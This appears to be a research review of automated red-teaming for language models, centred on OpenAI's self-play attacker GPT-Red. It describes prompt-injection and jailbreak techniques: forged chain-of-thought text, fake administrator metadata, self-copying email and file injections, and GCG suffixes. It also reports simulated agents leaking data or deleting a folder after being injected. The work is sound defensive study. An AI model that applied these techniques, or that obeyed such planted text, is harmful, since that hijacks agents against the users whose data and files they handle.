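|---|---|
| Web browsing and research | The text of one website |
| Connected services such as Gmail | An email body or a calendar description |
| Functions supplied by a developer | One output that could contain third-party text |
| Coding | Selected files, or a tool response |
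| Operating a computer from screenshots | A marked area, such as a banner advertisement or a comment |
| Finding images and documents | A picture added to the results or replacing one of them |

For the last two kinds, GPT-Red uses OpenAI's image generator and can submit only an image. When the image replaces a real document, it must keep the facts the agent needs. In one example, GPT-Red produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a false web address to which the agent was supposed to send data.

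Direct injections need a different set-up. A system or developer message gives the defender a rule that a program can check, such as keeping a PIN secret or putting text into a set format, and the attacker writes a lower-ranked message to make the defender break it. The attacker can't persuade the program to give a wrong verdict, as it might persuade a judge model, but the program can have gaps. In one case, the rule banned emojis and other symbols, and the attacker requested a reply in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. In another, the defender had to write valid JSON, a data format that requires matching brackets, and the attacker requested an object at least 50 levels deep so that the defender would lose count of the brackets.

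OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit edge cases like these. The Chinese example is mainly a fault in the check, since a user who writes to a chatbot in Chinese has not hijacked it. Some of the attacker's successes in training, and some of the attacks in a benchmark that OpenAI built from them, will therefore not have been real hijackings. OpenAI acknowledges that ambiguous tasks and errors in labels or rewards sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

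The jailbreak tasks start with an ordinary conversation, which the attacker steers towards a request for forbidden help in one or several turns. For example, a conversation about debugging could turn into a request for help with malware. A judge scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise that score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or answering safely. OpenAI discards attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for it in another form, such as a translation, because the user would learn nothing new. It also discards conversations that a real user would be unlikely to have.

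### Whether the attacker has to learn too

All this is expensive, so it matters whether a prompted attacker would have trained the defender just as well. OpenAI compared three attackers on direct injections, with a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. The first was a frozen model prompted to attack, the second was a frozen model that could also test drafts on the defender, and the third learned by self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on tests it had not trained on.

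AdvGame's defender also resisted some attacks less well when its attacker never improved. But neither experiment included an attacker that had finished training beforehand. Including one would help show whether a defender needs an opponent that changes with it or just a strong one.

That gap matters because GPT-5.6, the production model, seems to have been trained against GPT-Red only after GPT-Red was finished. According to OpenAI's post, the company finished training GPT-Red, then used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. Self-play produced GPT-Red and the defenders it trained against, while GPT-5.6 became more robust through a more familiar kind of adversarial training, with much better attacks.

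### 84% against 13%

OpenAI's best-known result uses scenarios from the second Gray Swan competition, which Dziemian and colleagues described. OpenAI copied the scenarios internally, removed the human-written attacks, and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%.

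GPT-Red had two advantages over a language model that simply writes an attack. It could test drafts on the target, and it had trained to attack. OpenAI separated these by giving the same job to GPT-5.5, the model from which GPT-Red started:

- GPT-5.5 writing a single attack, with no access to the target, did about as well as people.
- GPT-5.5 with the query tool did significantly better.
- GPT-Red, which had both the tool and the training, did best by a clear margin.

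Part of the gap between 13% and 84% comes from being able to test drafts, which any capable model could do with the same access. The rest comes from training. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 after the same number of queries, and it also tended to make more queries.

The human figure of 13% is probably the average success rate of people's attacks, not the share of scenarios they managed to break. OpenAI's paper describes the comparison with people in terms of average ASR. In the competition, people broke Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest attack success rate, in 35% of its scenarios, so it would be odd if all of them together had broken GPT-5.1 in only 13%. Across all the models in the competition, 12.8% of submitted attacks succeeded, which is close to OpenAI's figure, though that one concerns GPT-5.1 alone.

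If the 13% is an average, OpenAI has compared the attack GPT-Red chose after repeated testing with a typical human attack. The people could also test an attack before submitting it, but many of them presumably did less testing than GPT-Red. The share of scenarios that at least one person broke would be higher than 13%, perhaps much higher. Pooling people's results made a similar difference in Nasr and colleagues' test, where people clearly beat the search attacker only as a group.

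OpenAI warns in a footnote that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it never considers. The test couldn't measure that ability because it fixed the scenarios in advance. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, says in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* that it is extremely persistent once it has found an attack, and very good at working out which version is most effective. OpenAI therefore gives GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and asks it to find all the variations.

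### Ten data-theft tasks in Codex

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten tasks in which an injection had to make a coding agent leak data. The agent was Codex, running on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or with this harness. The attacker worked through all ten tasks in one session, chose which to attack next, and could apply what it learned on one task to the others.

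OpenAI ran each attacker three times and counted the successful injections as the attackers used more tokens. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to succeed at harder ones. Both had the same harness, so the difference must come from GPT-Red's training or from chance. The test had only ten tasks and three runs per attacker, and the target was a small model. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a capable model can already find the easy injections without special training, so training can help only on the hard ones.

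### How GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI generated attacks with GPT-Red and measured how often each succeeded over several trials against a defender. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search and function calling, and all of agentic coding. The table gives the main results from OpenAI's paper and post.

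| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| New direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red, in the competition scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Old human attacks from the competition | None succeeded, after a person corrected one grading error |
| Strongest held-out attacks, held-out datasets and coding | GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the set |

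An update to the system card, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, gives more exact figures for indirect injections. The smaller models were, if anything, slightly harder to attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, the largest of the three models; 3.32% for Terra; and 2.94% for Luna, the smallest.

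These figures range from practically no failures to almost one in two, largely because of how OpenAI chose the attacks. The 0.05% and 3.77% figures are averages over every attempt GPT-Red made, including the poor ones. One of the held-out sets contains only the half of the attacks that had worked best, and the others contain tasks or whole areas that GPT-5.6 had not trained on. Suppose GPT-Red writes 100 attacks, of which 90 never work and ten work half the time. The average success rate is 5%, but if the test used only the best ten, the rate would be 50% for the same model.

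MIT Technology Review reports that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on GPT-5, from August 2025, and less than 23% of the time on GPT-5.6. That is a large improvement, but the 23% figure matters more than the 0.05% figure to an outside attacker who gets hold of a strong attack.

Indirect injections succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones. Indirect ones are harder to resist because the model still has to use the page or email that contains the attack. The competition scenarios also differed more from GPT-5.6's training than the direct scenarios did, so the type of injection may not explain the whole gap.

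The perfect score against human attacks is the weakest evidence in the table, because people wrote those attacks in 2025 for older models and nobody adapted them to GPT-5.6. Other fixed tests have also become too easy. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the versions released in ChatGPT in August, Sol scores 1.000 on known injections in connected services, but GPT-5.5 Instant had already scored 1.000 at its launch. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that Sol scored 0.910 in the original system card when the injection was in the output of a developer's function, so about 9% of those attacks presumably worked.

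A low success rate per attempt also gives less protection against an attacker who keeps trying, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* notes of the roughly 3.8% of attempts that still succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 32% of the time.

### How much of the improvement is due to GPT-Red

OpenAI reports that, on its hardest direct injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy but not on attacks from strong automated attackers, resisted 5.2% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

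GPT-5.6 differs from both older models in many other ways, including its general ability. OpenAI doesn't report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, which would be the right comparison. Still, the change from 5.2% to 95.9% is hard to explain without the training, because it is so large and is on exactly the kind of attack that OpenAI's attackers specialised in. It is harder to tell whether the training caused the smaller gains.

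GPT-5.6 could also have become more robust by doing less. OpenAI says it tested general abilities and unnecessary refusals, and found that ordinary abilities were unaffected. The post gives no figures for either. The claim is believable, at least for agents, because the reward requires a defender to complete the user's task.

GPT-Red or closely related attackers supplied the training attacks and most of the test attacks. A model could therefore do well on nearly every test in OpenAI's paper by learning to resist only this family of attackers. An independent attacker would be a better check, and the Gray Swan benchmark results that Anthropic published showed almost no improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

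Sol's 20% within 15 attempts on that benchmark is consistent with OpenAI's figure of 3.77% per attempt, since at that rate at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 44% of the time. The lack of improvement over GPT-5.5 is harder to explain, because OpenAI saw robustness increase with each model. GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, so the comparison covers only the latest step in that training. But if that step had helped against attackers in general, the Gray Swan result should show a larger improvement.

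### Conversations, images and jailbreaks

OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks over several turns, and jailbreaks. MIT Technology Review reports that it is not yet good at using images or at attacks that need a conversation with the target, which human attackers would manage easily.

Results for GPT-5.6 fit this account. OpenAI's August document includes a jailbreak test in which attackers adapt and escalate over a conversation. OpenAI reports that Sol and Luna did about as well on it as recent predecessors, with no clear gain like the one on injections. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the August models are not the versions released in July and OpenAI tested their safety at their lowest reasoning settings. OpenAI also describes the jailbreak test as unfinished. Even so, the improvement seems concentrated where GPT-Red had trained most.

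For jailbreaks, OpenAI relies more on safeguards around the model, such as classifiers that can stop an answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia processor. The company planned to continue automated testing after release. The jailbreak test on the model alone leaves these safeguards out, so it doesn't measure how hard ChatGPT is to jailbreak.

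OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that others can't use it to attack models. Outside researchers can test GPT-5.6 with their own attackers, but they can't reproduce the 84% result or check how GPT-Red would do on other tasks. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told MIT Technology Review that self-play was a good approach and the results looked very promising. She expects human expertise to remain very important and would like to know where human testing is most needed. TechRepublic wrote in its report on the system card that independent tests are needed to find out how well the results carry over to other applications.

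### Training since July

OpenAI has since given GPT-Red a new goal. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes a company post from 25 September, which reported that GPT-Red had found injections that make an agent carry out a harmful task and also copy the injection into its own output. In one simulated example, an agent replying to an email included the full original message, with the injection, in its reply. If the recipient's agent then read the reply, it could do the same. In other examples, agents copied the injection into files, code comments and Slack messages, and in one of these the agent also deleted a folder of reports.

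The finding dates from 27 June, before OpenAI announced GPT-Red. The email and file tests used internal models based on GPT-5.4 mini, and the Slack test used GPT-5.5. OpenAI's examples show one agent reproducing the injection, but Cross notes that they do not show it passing along a chain of agents. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tools. Under GPT-Red's earlier training goals, an attack was complete once a single agent had done something harmful, so training on those goals alone did not reward the attacker for making its injections spread. OpenAI has made self-copying an explicit training objective so that later models can learn to resist it.

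## Do self-play attackers find new attacks?

OpenAI has said at least twice that its automated attackers found new kinds of attack. In December 2025, it said it had released a security update for its Atlas browser because its automated testing had found a "new class of prompt-injection attacks". In July 2026, it said an early version of GPT-Red had found a novel class of direct prompt injection (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI has described only the GPT-Red attack in detail.

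### New wording, new techniques and new weaknesses

An attack can be new in its wording, its technique, or the class of weakness it exploits. Suppose a known injection tells an agent that its restaurant search is finished and that its next job is to add a calendar entry called "hello". An attack that makes the same claim in other words has new wording. An attack that presents the calendar entry as a step the user has already approved uses a different technique, because it overrides the user's instructions in a different way. A new class of weakness is a flaw in the target that no known technique had used. One example was the discovery that models obey instructions in web pages as well as in the chat, a flaw that attackers have since exploited with many techniques.

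Whether the attacks use new techniques matters to a developer who trains a model on them, because training on a thousand rewordings of one technique may make the model resistant only to that technique.

A program can check whether an attack differs from the attacker's earlier ones, but a person has to search the literature and ask other testers to find out whether it is new to everyone. Most published figures compare an attacker's attacks only with one another, so they measure variety rather than whether the attacks are new to the field.

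### Measuring variety

The simplest measure is word overlap, which counts the words or short phrases that two attacks share. It treats "The search is done" and "Your lookup has finished" as completely different because they share no words, although both make the same claim. He and colleagues point out that word overlap can also make attacks with different techniques look alike when they have the same goal, because details such as email addresses and account numbers dominate the comparison.

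Embedding distance is meant to capture meaning. A model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and a program compares the directions of two vectors a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

In a simplified example, suppose the claim that the search is done has the vector (1, 0) and an unrelated question about the weather has the vector (0, 1). If an attack containing both has the vector (1, 1), its cosine similarity to the claim alone is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Adding the question raises the distance from 0 to 0.29 without changing how the attack works. RL-Hammer's attackers learned tricks of both kinds when Wen and colleagues rewarded them for variety. PISmith's entropy bonus has a similar weakness, because an attacker can spread its probability over many wordings of one technique.

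Sorting attacks by technique is harder to fool. A person or a language model reads each attack and identifies how it overrides the instructions, as Dziemian and colleagues did with their 27 strategies. The result depends on how fine the categories are, and a fixed list cannot include a technique that nobody has thought of. One attack can also combine several techniques.

### GPT-Red's fake chain of thought

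OpenAI's strongest claim of novelty is for an attack it calls a fake chain of thought. A reasoning model writes private notes, its chain of thought, before it acts or answers. GPT-Red can't edit those notes, but it can edit a search result so that part of it reads like them. In OpenAI's published example, the result contained realistic content, then fake notes about what a made-up policy required, then a command that would send simulated user data to an outside server. The target model referred to the fake notes as its own earlier reasoning and ran the command.

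Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review that this is like telling someone that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already verified it. The model then simply repeats the answer, he said.

OpenAI says that the attack works reliably on a wide range of models and that GPT-Red has produced many variations of it. It also considers GPT-Red's attacks highly diverse, even within a single scenario, but bases this on reading them and gives no count of techniques. Of the eight randomly chosen attacks it published, at least three contain imitation reasoning. Another is disguised as a failed check in a software project, and another hides its instruction in the description of a cryptocurrency. Eight attacks are too few to estimate proportions, but they suggest that GPT-Red has more than one technique and often uses imitation reasoning.

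Many of the other attacks OpenAI describes use familiar techniques. When the company tested GPT-Red on an agent that runs an office vending machine, the successful attack included false metadata attributing the message to a trusted administrator. PAIR's instructions had already suggested appeals to authority in 2023. One of OpenAI's attackers got a model to produce a banned word by writing the word as character codes, which is also an old technique. In a cleverer attack, the target had to keep a PIN secret. The attacker pretended to help by requesting a search pattern that would detect whether the PIN had leaked, but any pattern that worked would have contained the PIN.

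### Why models accept imitation reasoning

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation of why such attacks work. Tags mark the role of each part of a model's input, such as user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. The provider's software adds the tags, and an attacker normally can't. Tool tags mark text as only data, while reasoning tags mark it as conclusions the model has already reached and can act on. But Ye and colleagues argue that models judge the role mainly by how the text sounds, so an injection that sounds like reasoning gets the trust the model gives its own reasoning. They call this role confusion.

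Ye and colleagues tested the idea with their own version of the attack, which they call chain-of-thought forgery. A language model writes imitation reasoning in the target's style that justifies complying, and a program adds it to the request. The attacker sends one message and never revises it. They tested six OpenAI models from 2025 with 313 harmful requests. The forgery succeeded on more than 80% of requests to o4-mini and the two open gpt-oss models, and on 17% to 52% of requests to the three GPT-5 models. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time, although Ye and colleagues took the standard jailbreak figures from OpenAI's model documents instead of rerunning those attacks.

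The forgery also worked as an indirect injection. An agent was asked to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to upload a file of secrets. A fake user command alone succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on most models and 26% on gpt-oss-20b. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%.

Two variations on the forgery help show why it works. When Ye and colleagues replaced plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, the success rate fell only from 63% to 60%, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. When they kept the argument but removed the target's characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In a longer write-up, they add that changing only the phrase "The user" to "The request" lowered it by 19%.

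They also looked inside the models. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, then trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b and recorded the average probability it gave that the model's reasoning was reasoning:

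| Tags on the conversation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags on everything | 85% |

The style of the text evidently affected the model internally in much the same way as the reasoning tag, and outweighed a tag that contradicted it. In the jailbreak test, forged reasoning scored 79% on average, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. The forgery scored 29% when the style was removed.

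Success also rose with the score, from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest. But these 626 attempts include both the forgeries and their restyled versions, so success would rise with the score even if the score only distinguished the two versions. In a more convincing test with ordinary injections, Ye and colleagues introduced the same command in 212 ways, some as simple as stating that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% where the model's activity looked least like its response to user text to 70% where it looked most like it. The trend also held among the introductions that claimed to come from the user. The classifiers were tested only on open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the evidence for GPT-5 comes only from its behaviour.

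If Ye and colleagues are right, fake reasoning, fake user commands and fake system messages all exploit the same flaw. Attackers had been imitating users and system messages for years, so the fake chain of thought would be a new technique but not a new class of weakness. OpenAI could reply that reasoning gets more trust than any other text and needs its own defence. Nearly all of these attacks worked on GPT-5.1 despite its training on the instruction hierarchy, which supports that reply.

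GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted nearly all attacks of this kind. Ye and colleagues agree that the leading closed models now mostly withstand forged reasoning, but they think these models have learned to discount text that doesn't quite sound like their own reasoning, and still don't identify where text comes from. If so, a better imitation might succeed, and a model that discounts its own reasoning may also reason less well.

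### Who found it first

In August 2025, OpenAI launched a public contest to find weaknesses in gpt-oss-20b, and Ye and Cui won a prize for chain-of-thought forgery. Ye and colleagues say they developed the attack in "late 2025", but it probably existed by the end of August. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) announced another team's ranking on 27 August, which suggests that entries had closed by then.

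MIT Technology Review's original article on GPT-Red did not mention the work of Ye and colleagues, who contacted the magazine after publication. OpenAI then told the magazine that GPT-Red had discovered its version of the attack before the team first mentioned theirs in a blog post about the contest. OpenAI also added a footnote to its paper, describing the attack as independently novel when GPT-Red found it and crediting the team with discovering it in concurrent work.

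The magazine article doesn't date GPT-Red's discovery, so it is unclear whether it came before or after the contest entry. OpenAI compared the discovery with the blog post, not with the contest entry. GPT-Red's creators said in July 2026 that they had been working on it for more than a year, so it could have found the attack before the contest began. OpenAI also ran the contest, but neither side suggests that the entry influenced GPT-Red.

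Other people were trying similar attacks. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago jailbroke the same open model by placing a request in a template of compliant-sounding reasoning and repeating the template up to 1,500 times. Ye and colleagues also list 2025 attacks on reasoning by Kuo and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, the team whose ranking MCML announced. In Gray Swan's competition in late 2025, imitating the model's reasoning had the highest success rate of 27 strategies.

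The exact order of discovery matters less for judging self-play. OpenAI reports that a trained attacker reached a technique that skilled people were finding at about the same time. This is stronger evidence of discovery than the results for PAIR or Rainbow Teaming, whose designers supplied the tactics. But it doesn't show that self-play finds techniques people would miss.

### Does self-play cause the variety?

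GPT-Red could have found varied attacks because it trained against changing defenders, or because it was a frontier model with a lot of computing power. Researchers have reported several relevant findings, but few include data.

| Finding | Data |
|---|---|
| In OpenAI's self-play runs, complex techniques such as the fake chain of thought appeared late | None, only a remark based on reading the attacks |
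| OpenAI's attackers were more likely to repeat themselves when only the attacker was training | None |
| OpenAI's attackers often repeated themselves in self-play against a single defender | None |
| Attacks that an early GPT-Red found against one of nine defenders did not always work on the others | Published, but the defenders were frozen |
| Self-RedTeam's attacks were more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender | Published, using embedding distance |

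The complex techniques may appear late because defenders force the attacker to improve, or because difficult attacks take long training to learn.

OpenAI's remark about single defenders is a problem for self-play, because those attackers collapsed onto a few techniques even though the defender was learning too. Using many defenders seems to have mattered more than using one that learns. Suppose role-play works 90% of the time on one defender and 10% on another, and a claim of authority has the opposite rates. An attacker that always uses role-play succeeds half the time on average. One that tests which defender it faces and then picks the better technique succeeds 90% of the time, so training rewards keeping both techniques.

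The experiment with nine defenders supports this reasoning only indirectly. If an attack works on one defender and fails on another, the attacker may have used a different technique for each defender or tuned the wording of a single technique. The nine defenders were frozen, so the result also shows that an attacker can learn to adapt to its opponent without self-play.

Self-RedTeam provides the only direct numerical comparison. Liu and colleagues reported a 21.8% increase in variety in the first version of their paper and 17.8% in the later one. Both figures are based on embedding distance, which RL-Hammer's attackers increased by adding irrelevant text. Self-RedTeam didn't reward its attacker for this distance, so the attacker had no incentive to inflate the score that way. Still, we can't tell from these figures how much of the increase came from new techniques and how much from new wording.

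Training against a defender that learns may also produce different techniques at different times, because the attacker may use a single technique until the defender resists it. A developer would then need to save attacks from the whole run to get many techniques, since the final attacker might use only a few. OpenAI's records of rising and falling success fit this pattern, but a better test would be to train one attacker by self-play and another against fixed defenders, with the same computing budget, and sort all their attacks by technique.

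### When more attacks give a weaker defence

He et al. studied repetition in attackers trained against a fixed target and measured how much it hurts the developer. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal, and saved every injection that worked at any point in training. They then trained the target agent on each collection separately. PISmith's collection was larger, so it should have produced the more robust agent if more successful attacks made better training material.

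They tested the agents on 40 combinations from AgentDojo, ten from each of its four settings, using three attacks that the agents had not trained on. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates chat tags. The other two were TAP and a genetic search like the one Nasr and colleagues used, each with about 250 tries per combination. The test score is the success rate of whichever attack did best, so a lower score means a more robust agent.

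He et al. trained the agents in two ways. In supervised training, the agent learned to repeat the actions it had taken when there was no injection. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward only if it finished the user's task and did not carry out the attacker's. The table also includes PIPETTE, their own attacker, which earns an extra reward for new techniques.

| Agent and attacker | Working attacks saved | Highest ASR after reinforcement learning | Highest ASR after supervised training |
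|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke 69% of the training combinations on Qwen at least once, compared with 33% for RL-Hammer. But after reinforcement learning, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was hijacked in 47.5% of the test combinations, while the agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks was hijacked in 27.5%.

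That is the widest gap of the four comparisons, at 19 hijackings against 11, each out of 40 combinations. Two equally robust agents could differ by that much by chance perhaps one time in 15. In the other three comparisons, the agents differ by only one or two combinations, and in one PISmith's agent did better. So the results are good evidence that collecting more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are worse training material than RL-Hammer's.

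Supervised training lowered attack success rates partly by sacrificing usefulness. The Llama agent completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training, 15% or 16% after training on the two older collections, and 30% after training on PIPETTE's attacks.

### Rewarding an attacker for new techniques

He and colleagues suspected that PISmith and RL-Hammer kept applying the same few techniques to more tasks. To reward technique and not wording, PIPETTE keeps a dictionary of the techniques its attacker has already used:

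1. A language model reads each successful attack and explains how it draws the agent away from the user's task, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. An embedding model turns the explanations into vectors, and the program looks for a small set of components that can rebuild them, with each explanation using only a few.
3. A language model gives each component a name and a description, and the program merges near-duplicates.
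4. When a new attack succeeds, a grader sees the most relevant descriptions and rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain it.

In step 2, the explanations form the columns of a matrix X, the components form the columns of D, and Γ records how much of each component goes into each explanation. The program minimises

½ × ‖X − DΓ‖² + α × (sum of the absolute values in Γ).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many components. This lets an attack count as a mixture of known techniques rather than as something new.

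The program rescales the grader's rating to between 0 and 1, which gives the explainability score, ES. The extra reward is

success × (1 − ES),

where success is 1 or 0. Suppose the dictionary contains the technique of claiming that the user's task is finished. An attack that makes this claim in fresh words would get a rating of 5, an ES of 1 and no extra reward. If an attack instead presented its instruction as an item on the agent's to-do list, the grader might give it a 2. Its ES would then be 0.25 and its extra reward 0.75. A failed attack gets nothing, so the attacker can't profit from writing nonsense that no technique explains.

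The program rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals and keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't keep earning the reward with one discovery or by returning to a technique it had dropped.

To check for repetition, He and colleagues built dictionaries from each attacker's successes and measured how well those dictionaries explained ChatInject's attacks, which none of the attackers had seen. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped improving or fell after the early stages. PIPETTE's score reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. This is the clearest published sign that the two older attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, stop finding new techniques. However, the test covers only one family of unseen attacks, and nobody has checked the grader against human judgments.

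Training on PIPETTE's attack collections produced the most robust agent in all four comparisons. Those collections were also the largest, and He and colleagues don't claim that wider coverage is the only reason for the improvement. A fairer test would train agents on equal numbers of attacks from each attacker.

The complete method adds a new way of training the defender, in which the agent checks each tool output for instructions and receives feedback on individual tokens. With it, the genetic search's success rate on GPT-OSS-20B fell from 92.5% to 10%, and the agent still completed almost as many ordinary tasks. The search wrote its attacks with a model of only 4 billion parameters, so a stronger attacker might do better.

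PIPETTE rewards techniques that are new to its own attacker, even if other researchers may already know them. One of its two published examples claims that the task is complete, and a benchmark that He and colleagues use already has an attack called Completion. Like RL-Hammer and PISmith, PIPETTE attacks a target that doesn't change, so the study can't show whether self-play attackers also repeat themselves. He and colleagues left repeated rounds of attack and defence for later, partly because a new attacker might succeed too rarely to learn. Applying their dictionary to attacks from GPT-Red or Self-RedTeam would measure variety better than embedding distance or OpenAI's reading of examples.

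### Injections that copy themselves

The self-copying injections that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 are new in their goal. An attacker can pursue copying with any technique that makes an agent write text the attacker chooses. For example, an email that claims to come from an administrator could tell the agent to include the whole message in its reply.

Researchers had also considered this goal before. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that injections could spread like computer worms, and demonstrated this with a simulated assistant that could read emails and send them to the user's contacts. OpenAI's finding shows that much newer models can still be made to copy an injection, and not only in emails. The copying would be better evidence of invention if GPT-Red began doing it without being asked.

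## Do the attacks, and the attackers, transfer to other models?

Attack transfer means that an attack found against one model also works on another. Attacker generalisation means that a trained attacker can write new, working attacks for models, goals or harnesses it did not train on. Researchers often call both "transfer", but an attacker can generalise well even if its individual attacks transfer poorly, and vice versa.

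### Three attacks on three models

Suppose an attacker can query three models and must make each one add a calendar entry called "hello". It tests drafts on each model and submits whatever works on that model.

| Attack | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, found on A | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Claim of authority, found on B | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Imitation reasoning, found on C | Fails | Fails | Works |

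The attacker has broken all three models, each with a different attack. None of these attacks works on either of the other two models, so attack transfer is zero out of six attempts. If the attacker had trained only against A and B, its success on C would be an example of attacker generalisation.

Suppose a second attacker uses only role-play and writes a single prompt that works on A and B but not on C. It breaks two of the three models. The prompt transfers from A to B and from B to A, but not from either to C, so two of four transfer attempts succeed. The second attacker's attacks transfer better than the first's, even though it breaks fewer models.

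### GCG's suffixes on commercial models

The best-known transfer results are from 2023, when Zou and colleagues tested suffixes from their gradient search, GCG, on commercial models whose weights they couldn't access. They built two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and a third on Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco. The table shows the share of 388 new harmful requests that each commercial model answered.

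| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

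The most quoted figures come from the last row, which counts a request as answered if any of four suffixes worked, including one made by joining the other three. For PaLM 2, the team also sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful, so the 66% success rate is based on up to 32 tries per request. A single suffix worked on between a third and a half of requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 1.8% with no attack. Almost none of the attacks worked on Claude 2.

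In the run on four open models, the suffix's success on commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, although the loss on the open models did not get worse. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the suffix had begun to depend on details of the open models that other models did not share.

*AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against attacks that transfer between models, found a similar pattern when it moved suffixes between requests. Suffixes with a high final loss, which would count as failures under GCG, worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for low-loss suffixes. The comparison used only 15 suffixes, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it also suggests that a suffix fitted closely to one case is less useful elsewhere.

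### Suffixes that stay with their own model

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested on 13 open models whether one suffix could break almost any model, as many readers had concluded from the 2023 results. They rebuilt three suffixes for each combination of Vicuna and Guanaco used in the 2023 work. To exclude requests that a model would have answered anyway, they subtracted its attack success rate without a suffix from its rate with one.

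The suffixes transferred to some models, such as MPT-7B, but not to others. They had no effect on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Developers had trained these three with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Models that had only learned to imitate good replies were much easier to attack, even when they refused most harmful requests without a suffix.

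Meade and colleagues then built suffixes directly on the preference-trained models. These did not transfer reliably either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, and often did not work on the model they were built on. On Llama 2 13B, the average suffix raised the success rate by only four percentage points. Zou and colleagues had reported an 88% success rate on Llama 2 7B with one shared suffix, so GCG's results evidently vary widely between runs and set-ups.

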